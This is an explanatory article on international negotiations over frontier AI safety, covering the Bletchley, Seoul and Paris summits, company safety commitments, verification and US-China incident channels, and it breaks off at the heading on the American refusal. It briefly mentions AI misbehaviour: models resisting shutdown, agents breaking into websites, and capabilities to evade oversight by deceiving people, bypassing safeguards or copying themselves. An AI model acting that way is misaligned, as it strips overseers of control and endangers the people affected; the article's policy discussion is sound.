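# International negotiations over frontier AI safety: summits, agreements and verification

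## What states negotiate when they negotiate about AI safety

In international negotiations over AI safety, governments try to agree on how they and the companies in their countries should handle the dangers of the most capable AI models. The first AI safety summit met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Since then, governments have held three more summits and have also negotiated at the United Nations, in the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and in direct meetings between the United States and China. Most of the resulting texts are not legally binding, and much of the arguing has been over what to leave out of them.

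### Frontier AI and who builds it

The models at issue are called "frontier AI". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, defines them as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and plan a holiday, while a narrow system does a single job such as reading X-rays. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the models it covers change over time, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now.

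AI companies had set a slightly higher threshold. When four of them founded an industry body in July 2023, they reserved "frontier" for models that *exceed* the best existing ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that this "moving-target term" left every existing model outside the rules. The British wording, "match or exceed", answers part of the objection because it includes the best models of the day, but it still excludes models slightly behind them.

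Few organisations can build a frontier model, largely because training and running one takes so much computing power (compute). The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel cited in UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The models are nearly as concentrated. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly survey of the field, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, with companies making over 90 per cent of the world total. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) counted 13 from the rest of the world.

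Private investment is even more lopsided. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI (The Next Web, 2026), though these figures exclude any spending by the Chinese state. The gap in model performance is much smaller. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that the top American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Companies in both countries also depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. This is a large part of why export controls (national rules that restrict the sale of such goods abroad) keep coming up in talks that are nominally about safety.

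An agreement that did not include both the United States and China would fail to cover most frontier models. Yet most of the governments taking part in negotiations build no frontier models and have little to give up. Some of them, the "middle powers" such as the UK, France, Canada and Japan, still influence the rules. Many poorer states take part to seek capacity-building, meaning help to obtain the compute, skills, data and institutions needed to use and govern AI.

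### How a summit text comes about

The host of an AI summit chooses the theme and the guest list, which settles a good deal before drafting begins. Britain wanted a small, focused discussion at Bletchley and capped attendance at around 100. India opened its February 2026 summit to 300,000 people (Brookings, 2026). TIME judged that the Indian summit, like the Paris one a year earlier, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host's AI industry as a venue for diplomacy.

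Sherpas are the officials who negotiate a text on a leader's behalf before the leaders meet. One example is Jonathan Black, whom the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black* lists as both British sherpa for the G7 and G20 and the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit. He and Matt Clifford, also a representative, began discussions with other countries in early September 2023, about two months before the summit.

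Drafts rarely become public, but Transformer's *Leaked* printed a version of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before that summit opened. The draft already set out priorities and acknowledged earlier work, though its opening line still read "Participants from XX countries". At that stage, states bargain over adjectives and which institutions to mention. On 4 February, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the drafts had retreated on human rights, job protection and the environment. They also gave more prominence to the UN and less to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The shift is substantive because China has a seat at the UN but not at the OECD.

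Finally, each state signs or declines. A government that has failed to change the wording can do little more than keep its name off. In New Delhi, the Indian hosts held their text back for a day. "We are just trying to maximise the number," the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 signatories by then and hoped to pass 80. Fortune (2026) reported a final count of 88 countries and international organisations.

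A summit host who wants as many signatures as possible has a reason to cut any phrase that a state might refuse to sign, which is probably part of why these texts are so bland. But even a bland text may not win every signature. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models), told Transformer that the Paris draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes", and the United States and Britain still declined to sign the final version.

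### Declarations, treaties, pledges and channels

These summits produce political declarations, which governments endorse without becoming legally bound by them. Diplomats signal the difference through word choice. The US government reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts, according to *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, its submission to the UN's International Law Commission. A Council of Europe table of terms lists "will" as the non-binding counterpart of "shall", and "participants" as the counterpart of "parties". The governments at Bletchley used non-binding wording such as "we affirm" and "we welcome" in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

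An American president can accept a non-binding text without a vote in Congress, and a successor can drop it just as easily. If a government breaks its word, the others can complain, which is sometimes useful. The State Department's rule in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, gives the Helsinki Final Act as its example of a non-binding document. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc quoted that 1975 East–West text at their own governments for years.

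A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once enough of them have. Breach then has legal consequences. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, if one side of a two-party treaty seriously violates it, the other can end or suspend it. The only such treaty on AI so far covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and was adopted in May 2024 by the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU). The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, including the United States, the UK and the EU but not China. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Only the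 EU, which is not a member, has ratified it, so the treaty does not yet bind anyone, more than two years after its adoption.

A company pledge commits a firm but places no duty on any state. At the 2024 Seoul summit, for instance, AI companies pledged to develop safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. A firm that breaks its pledge risks little more than bad publicity, unless a national law requires the same thing.

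A bilateral channel is a smaller, more practical arrangement that lets two governments reach each other. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the United States and China decided in September 2026 to set one up. At most, such a channel obliges both governments to answer and to tell the truth, and if one doesn't, the other will start to ignore it. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the real questions were whether the text defines an "incident" and who would staff each end. Journalists write that two countries "agreed" whether the result is a channel, a declaration or a treaty, so the word doesn't indicate legal force.

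### One pledge, taken apart

Suppose two countries each promise to "test dangerous models before release". Real pledges are often no more precise.

A company in state A finishes a new model. Testers check whether it can help a novice grow a pathogen or break into a water plant's controls, and whether it resists being switched off. Testing a model to find out what it can do and what risks it poses is called evaluation. The testers write a report, and state A considers its promise kept.

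B has only A's word for that. B wants to know that the tests took place, that the model on sale is the one the testers saw, and that the testers tried hard to make it misbehave. Verification means checking these things in ways B can trust. The evaluation report may be evidence, but if B cannot check it, B is still relying on A's word.

Now suppose the model passes, goes on sale, and a month later software agents running on it break into a hospital network in B. A hasn't broken the pledge, but B needs incident notification, a warning from A's government that a serious accident, attack or loss of control has happened. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either the American or Chinese government would assure the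 other that no deliberate attack was under way if such agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

The five-word pledge has other gaps. Nobody knows which models are dangerous until someone has tested them, so A can skip the tests on any model it considers safe. A company can also use a model internally for months before releasing it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert discussion in which one participant brought up a breach of internal data at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI researchers who were testing unreleased models. The pledge also doesn't require A to do anything if a model fails.

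Actual policies often supply one of these pieces without the others. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but, as Tanner and colleagues noted, the order does not directly mention testing. Ahead of the November 2026 talks with China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. Such an exchange would be useful but would not enable either side to check on the other.

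### The disputes that keep coming back

Scope means the subjects and risks that a meeting or agreement covers. The British chose two risks for the Bletchley summit. These were misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack carried out with a model's help, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums, saying that work there was already in progress. Critics thought this scope was far too narrow.

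States also negotiate over who takes part. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, invited China to Bletchley, and his predecessor Liz Truss attacked him for it. Sunak argued that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). But his deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" certain sessions among like-minded countries (Fortune, 2023).

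Negotiations over AI safety also take in other subjects, chiefly trade and development, whether or not the host wants them to. At Bletchley the Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui declared that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to American chip controls, which the United States had tightened two weeks earlier. Other governments also raise development. Tanner and colleagues found that in the consultations before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A diplomat from a country with no frontier lab may reasonably doubt that a text limited to frontier risk has much to offer.

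States disagree about whether anyone should verify that promises are kept. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The leaked Paris draft contained no such thresholds and no plan for producing them, and nobody was responsible for asking why.

### Several Western positions

Positions on AI safety cut across the divide between Western countries and China. In Paris, France, its EU partners and China signed a statement that the United States and Britain declined, as DW (2025) reported. The two countries that declined gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned of "excessive regulation", while a British spokesperson, quoted in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance". The EU has a binding AI law, but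 in 2026 it postponed the law's high-risk obligations by 16 months, and that June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and mineral supply chains.

The American position also changed in 2025. Under President Biden, the United States had signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe treaty, but the Trump administration refused to sign in Paris within weeks of taking office. "We totally reject global governance of AI," its delegation head, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi a year later, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United States then signed the summit's non-binding statement, and seven months later it agreed to the incident channel with China. Three decisions are limited evidence, but they are consistent with a government that accepts general statements and communication channels but rejects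 international supervision.

### The gatherings and talks

The table's dates for summer 2026 come from Tanner and colleagues. The table includes the Beijing summit of May 2026 because the US and Chinese governments used it to launch a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping last met on 19 November, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and plan to meet again in Miami, according to SGGP's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập kênh liên lạc*.

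| Date | Host and place | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK, Bletchley Park | Summit by invitation |
| May 2024 | Geneva (US and China) | Bilateral talks between officials |
| May 2024 | South Korea with the UK, Seoul | Summit by invitation |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France with India, Paris | Summit |
| February 2026 | India, New Delhi | Summit with public attendance |
| May 2026 | China, Beijing | US–China leaders' summit |
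| 15–17 June 2026 | France, Évian | G7 leaders' summit |
| 25–26 June 2026 | US, Washington | Pax Silica summit |
| 6–7 July 2026 | United Nations, Geneva | Global Dialogue of all member states |
| 17–20 July 2026 | China, Shanghai | Conference and high-level government meeting |
| September 2026 | US, Washington | US–China leaders' summit |
| 18–19 November 2026 | China, Shenzhen | Asia-Pacific (APEC) leaders' meeting, with US–China talks |
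| December 2026 | US, Miami | G20 leaders' summit |
| May 2027 | United Nations, New York | Global Dialogue, second session |

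## Bletchley Park and Seoul: summits limited to frontier safety (2023–2024)

British officials said they confined the Bletchley summit to misuse and loss of control because other international forums were not covering frontier models and only the companies building those models were testing them.

The existing forums they had in mind were the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD's AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said on a podcast that there had been no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, disagreed in a critique that quoted her, arguing that plenty of well-funded organisations, often linked to technology companies, already worked on frontier and catastrophic risks. Both could be right, since Donelan seems to have meant discussions between governments.

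A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework" when it came to testing, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He called the most extreme risk, losing control of AI altogether, unlikely and not something to lose sleep over. He also ruled out a rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. He therefore wanted Bletchley to produce a first international statement on the nature of the risks, with rules left for later.

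More than 100 organisations and individuals objected in an open letter two days before the summit opened. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations. They argued that AI was already harming people, some of whom had lost jobs because of an algorithm or had loan applications judged by their postcode (Cantwell-Corn 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were taking part in the summit and helping to shape the rules, while the workers and communities most affected were mostly excluded.

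The government responded to criticism of the summit's subject matter by saying that other forums were dealing with those harms. Its response to criticism of who attended was weaker. It had invited some civil society groups and held public events beforehand, but when governments endorsed a text on testing on the second day, AI companies were the only others to endorse it.

### The argument over inviting China

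James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed China's invitation in September 2023, during a row over alleged spying in the House of Commons. In a statement carried by HuffPost UK, he argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks if it shut out one of the leading AI nations. Sunak made much the same case in his speech. Both said a safety discussion without China would leave out a large part of the problem, but neither claimed that China was trustworthy.

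Opponents in their own party included Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, who said that China was a threat and not part of the "free world", and that the government's stance "smells of appeasement". The Independent reported that Liz Truss wrote to Sunak that no reasonable person would expect China to "abide by anything agreed at this kind of summit". Other MPs questioned whether China belonged in meetings about sensitive technology at all. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) argued that the summit could strengthen Britain's role in AI governance, but only with a delicate approach to China.

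Truss's objection is weaker against the Bletchley Declaration, which contains almost nothing a signatory could break, than it would be against a treaty under which one side might disarm while the other cheated. The worry about sensitive technology is harder to dismiss, and Britain partly accommodated it by treating the two days of the summit differently.

China took a full part on the first day. Wu Zhaohui shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China signed the declaration. Henshall reported that Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download them and had benefited Chinese developers. The Chinese delegation called for "equal emphasis on development and security" in a separate statement quoted in Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry*. It also urged other governments to give developing countries more of a say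 in AI governance, according to Belt and Road Portal's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. A group of Chinese scientists at the summit went further than their government by calling for an international regulatory body.

China's role on the second day is less clear. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" senior representatives, and Wu appeared in neither the official handshakes nor the group photograph. The next day Wu's ministry said he had been there. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) treated this as the meeting Sunak had chaired, but the ministry referred reporters to the British, who declined to comment on individual countries. Wu was junior to the others present, so protocol may partly explain the awkwardness. China did not back the text that came out of that day, and its ministry declined to say why.

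The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) has more practical content than the declaration. In it, ten countries and the EU recognised that governments have a growing role in ensuring that someone outside the developer tests frontier models before and after release. They planned to share the results, where it was safe, with other countries where the model would be on sale. They also expected to work with governments that had "aligned interests", a phrase unlikely to appeal to the Chinese government. Executives from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other firms joined the governments, but none from Chinese companies did.

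Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China and others had predicted that no agreement with it was possible, and that "both were wrong". China did sign the declaration, but it did not join the agreement on testing, so the sceptics were partly right.

Experts at the time disagreed about how much the signature was worth. Bill Drexel, a Washington analyst, told Henshall that American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate and space debris. He thought taking part in safety talks might also give Beijing time to develop its own AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied by citing the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while on bad terms. The treaty shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger, but it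 mainly restricted other countries from getting the bomb, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrict the United States and China themselves.

### What the Bletchley governments signed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration in November 2023, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. It describes two sources of danger from frontier models, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation. They accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

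The declaration also mentions the harms raised in the open letter. An early paragraph lists fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human rights, and the governments affirm that all of these are "critically important". Only transparency reappears in their agenda on frontier risk, where it means openness by the companies developing frontier models. The declaration sets out no programme of work on the harms the critics raised.

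Most of the governments' verbs are mild, such as "recognise" and "note". The firmest is "resolve", which they use four times:

- to work together, through existing forums, on AI that is safe and human-centred
- to intensify cooperation on frontier risks and bring in more countries
- to support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety
- to keep up a global dialogue on AI

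Each of these is a promise to keep talking or studying. The governments' agenda for frontier risk is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own. The qualifiers "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear five times in total, once before the verb "act" in the commitment to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

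The governments asked a little more of companies. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. Neither a company that ignored this encouragement nor its government would have broken a commitment.

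The governments did not say which capabilities are too dangerous, require anyone to test a model before release, promise to warn each other of accidents, or set up any means of checking on each other. They gave only one date for future work, saying that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration fell far short of a treaty, but it achieved Sunak's stated aim of an agreed account of the risks. That success was probably bigger than it looks now, because the United States and China endorsed the same sentence about catastrophic harm from AI despite their dispute over chip controls.

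### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a virtual session for leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. At the summit, leaders issued a declaration, ministers issued a statement and companies made a set of commitments. Press reports often conflate the three.

The leaders' text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), came from the same ten countries and the EU that had endorsed the Bletchley testing statement. It was broader than anything Sunak had proposed in 2023. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", mentioned the environment, cultural diversity and the UN's development goals, and pledged to protect "democratic values". Most of the text on safety testing was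 in an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, on cooperation between safety institutes.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' text, the most specific of the government documents from either summit. The ministers named two kinds of AI capability that could pose severe risks. The first is giving meaningful help to a non-state group that wants chemical or biological weapons. The second is a system's ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards, or copying itself and adapting without permission. The ministers left the threshold for "severe" to work out later with companies and researchers.

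The ministers said they had a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That wording excludes military systems and arguably models that a company uses only internally.

China sent officials, academics and company representatives to Seoul in person and joined the ministers' discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. It signed neither government text. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, adds that China did not rule out taking part in future. China signed at the Paris summit in 2025.

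China was unlikely to sign the leaders' declaration, given the list of countries and the line about democratic values. Its absence from the ministers' statement is harder to explain, because it had accepted similar language about control and misuse at Bletchley. One possible reason, though this is a guess, is a clause in which ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models built in their own countries. Testing was also the subject of the Bletchley text that China did not back. China's absence may not mean that it refused to sign, since Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley and are missing from the ministers' list too.

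| Text | Date | Signatories | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, UAE, UK, US, EU; New Zealand from October 2024 | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US, EU, with AI companies | Did not back it |
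| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US, EU | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | The original Bletchley signatories except Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand | Attended, did not sign |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | US: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, later also Magic and Nvidia; South Korea: Naver, Samsung Electronics; UAE: G42, Technology Innovation Institute; Canada: Cohere; France: Mistral AI; China: Zhipu AI, later also 01.AI and MiniMax | Zhipu AI signed, later also 01.AI and MiniMax; the government is not a party |

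### The companies' promise to stop

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. They agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The central idea is a threshold, which the companies define as the point at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. A company might decide, for example, that it will not tolerate a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It then tests its models to track how close they are to that point. If a model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests or protecting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from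 theft. It then assesses the remaining risk. Work can continue if that risk is below the threshold, but if no safeguard can bring it below, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

No government made a comparable promise at either summit. The words "develop or" matter because a model can be stolen or can misbehave inside the company before its release.

The weakness is that each company makes every decision itself. It picks the threshold, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It also runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It may withhold information from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and it may change its approach as long as it publicly explains why. Under the commitments, it should be possible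 to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they do not specify who should make that assessment.

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. He had some reason for caution. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

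### How far the companies kept to it

Three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added four companies to the list, two of them Chinese (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to twenty. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a framework.

The count comes from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and tracks these documents. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are borderline cases; IBM had summarised its existing AI governance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives a higher figure of eight defaulters out of twenty, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

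All three Chinese signatories had not published the frameworks they had promised, but neither had some companies from France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, so it is hard to treat this as a purely Chinese failing. The largest American developers all published theirs, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, and the commitments drew on them.

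METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the twelve published frameworks share several components, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards on release. So the promise did spread a common format, which is useful to anyone who later writes a rule.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard by a group that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Five leading American developers had published fuller versions, but some of these lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The index also noted that the new versions appeared as American and European legal deadlines approached. The law may therefore have done more than the pledge to bring about recent improvements.

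METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the first from September 2023 and five from 2026. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse changes made in version 3.0, from February 2026. The Seoul commitments allow a company to revise its approach if it gives reasons, so any signatory could weaken its promise to stop and still follow the procedure.

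Counting documents also does not show whether a company would stop. A company has to stop only if it judges its own model to be over the threshold, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model judged to be under it is safe or was assessed too leniently.

### The scientific report

Sunak had proposed a global expert panel, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, to publish a report on the state of AI science. The Bletchley summit instead led to a report commissioned by the UK government, which appointed Bengio to chair it, with a group of academics to write it and a panel of government nominees to advise him.

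The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the panel as nominees from the 30 countries invited to Bletchley, which would include China, plus the EU and the UN. The nominees were to advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home. This gave governments a stake in the report but left the drafting to scientists.

An interim edition came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers supported further reports and asked for the final version in time for Paris. The reports continued after the French hosts widened the summits' narrow agenda in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026. Its bibliography includes Amazon's and Naver's safety frameworks and several outside assessments of such frameworks, so policymakers can now use the report begun at Bletchley to find evidence about the promises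 made in Seoul.

### The network of safety institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley as its contribution to the testing agreement. The institute's first job was to have tests ready for the next generation of models, and it was also meant to help other countries build similar bodies.

In the Statement of Intent at Seoul, ten countries and the EU turned this into a plan for "an international network among key partners". They listed possible joint work, including sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring accidents, and exchanging or jointly building tests. They also wanted their technical methods to be compatible. This matters because one country's test result is of little use to another that cannot tell how the testers got it. Sharing remained voluntary, and nothing in the statement gave one country's institute the right to inspect a model in another.

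The members have since renamed the network, leaving out the word "safety". China did not sign the Statement of Intent and has remained outside the network. It later set up its own safety institute.

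## Paris, February 2025: a wider agenda and two refusals to sign

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, roughly ten times the cap at Bletchley. Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* lists five tracks:

- public-interest AI, to build open infrastructure with social, economic and environmental benefits
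- the future of work, to promote uses of AI that raise productivity and well-being
- innovation and culture, to help AI businesses work with the rest of the economy, especially the creative industries
- trust in AI, based on a scientific consensus about safety and security
- global governance

Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, was now part of one track. The agenda left out the possibility that AI could escape human control, and Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, said nobody had evidence of that risk. She attributed the interest in it at Bletchley to the excitement that followed ChatGPT. But Guillaume Poupard, the envoy for the trust track, thought Bletchley had begun to build a scientific consensus on risk, and that governments should now develop shared technical tools and standards.

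Bouverot's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of evidence about a risk is a reason to study it, and the governments at Bletchley had mostly promised to do that.

The French organisers also hoped to attract investment and make Europe a credible competitor to the United States and China, according to an Associated Press report in Dayton Daily News, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Two days of talks on catastrophic risk would have been an odd setting for courting investors. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced plans worth €200 billion for Europe.

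### The statement and what it left out

A working group on governance spent seven months preparing for the summit. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, reported in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. They wanted to survey the field, from technical standards to safety frameworks, and find points of consensus.

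The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a draft dated 7 February in which governments declared that they had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the final version they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums, a change nobody has publicly explained.

Most of the bargaining was over before the leaders arrived. The EU's member states had approved the endorsement on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy reserved its position on one initiative, a platform for public-interest AI, because it had too few details.

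The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final English text, which has six short paragraphs and six priorities. The signatories want wider access to AI, systems that are "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and more international cooperation. They also list three practical steps: the public-interest platform that nine countries founded, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. These steps are modest, but outsiders can check whether they exist, and the Bletchley governments had promised little of that kind.

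On severe risks, the signatories retreated a long way from Bletchley.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" harm is possible | No mention | Dropped |
| Misuse and loss of control | The two main dangers, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | No mention | Dropped |
| Frontier developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | No mention | Dropped |
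| False information | Special concern about AI amplifying disinformation | A promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | Kept |
| Human rights and transparency | "Critically important" | Among the stated aims | Kept |
| Scientific advice | A research network on frontier safety | A UN scientific panel on AI | Kept, with a wider subject |
| Energy and jobs | No specific initiative | Observatories for both | Added |
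| Public-interest AI | No specific initiative | A platform and incubator | Added |
| Open models and market concentration | No commitment | Support for open models; a wish to avoid concentration | Added |

The word "risks" appears once in the Paris statement, in the sentence about information integrity. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, without asking whether companies had kept them. Like the leaked draft, the final text contains no thresholds for severe risk. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

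The Australian government took a more favourable view. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the statement as building on the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. This has some merit, since a government that signed at Bletchley did not withdraw its warning by signing a different text in Paris. But 36 of the states that signed in Paris were not among the original 28 at Bletchley. Of these, only New Zealand had since added its own name to the Bletchley declaration, and nobody asked the other 35 to accept the declaration's warning about catastrophic harm.

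### Fifty-eight states

Press reports differ on how many countries signed. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gave 61, citing the French presidency, while BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gave 60. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) counted 58, plus the EU and the African Union.

The count of 58 is correct. Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 58 states, including the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 entries. The Canadian list is identical. Another version, Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), probably added to the confusion. Its 73 entries include Estonia twice, omit Cambodia, and include bodies such as the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. Neither Élysée list contains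 61 countries.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also signed at Bletchley but, like the United States and Britain, do not appear on the list of Paris signatories. These four absences attracted little attention and may not have been refusals.

### The American refusal

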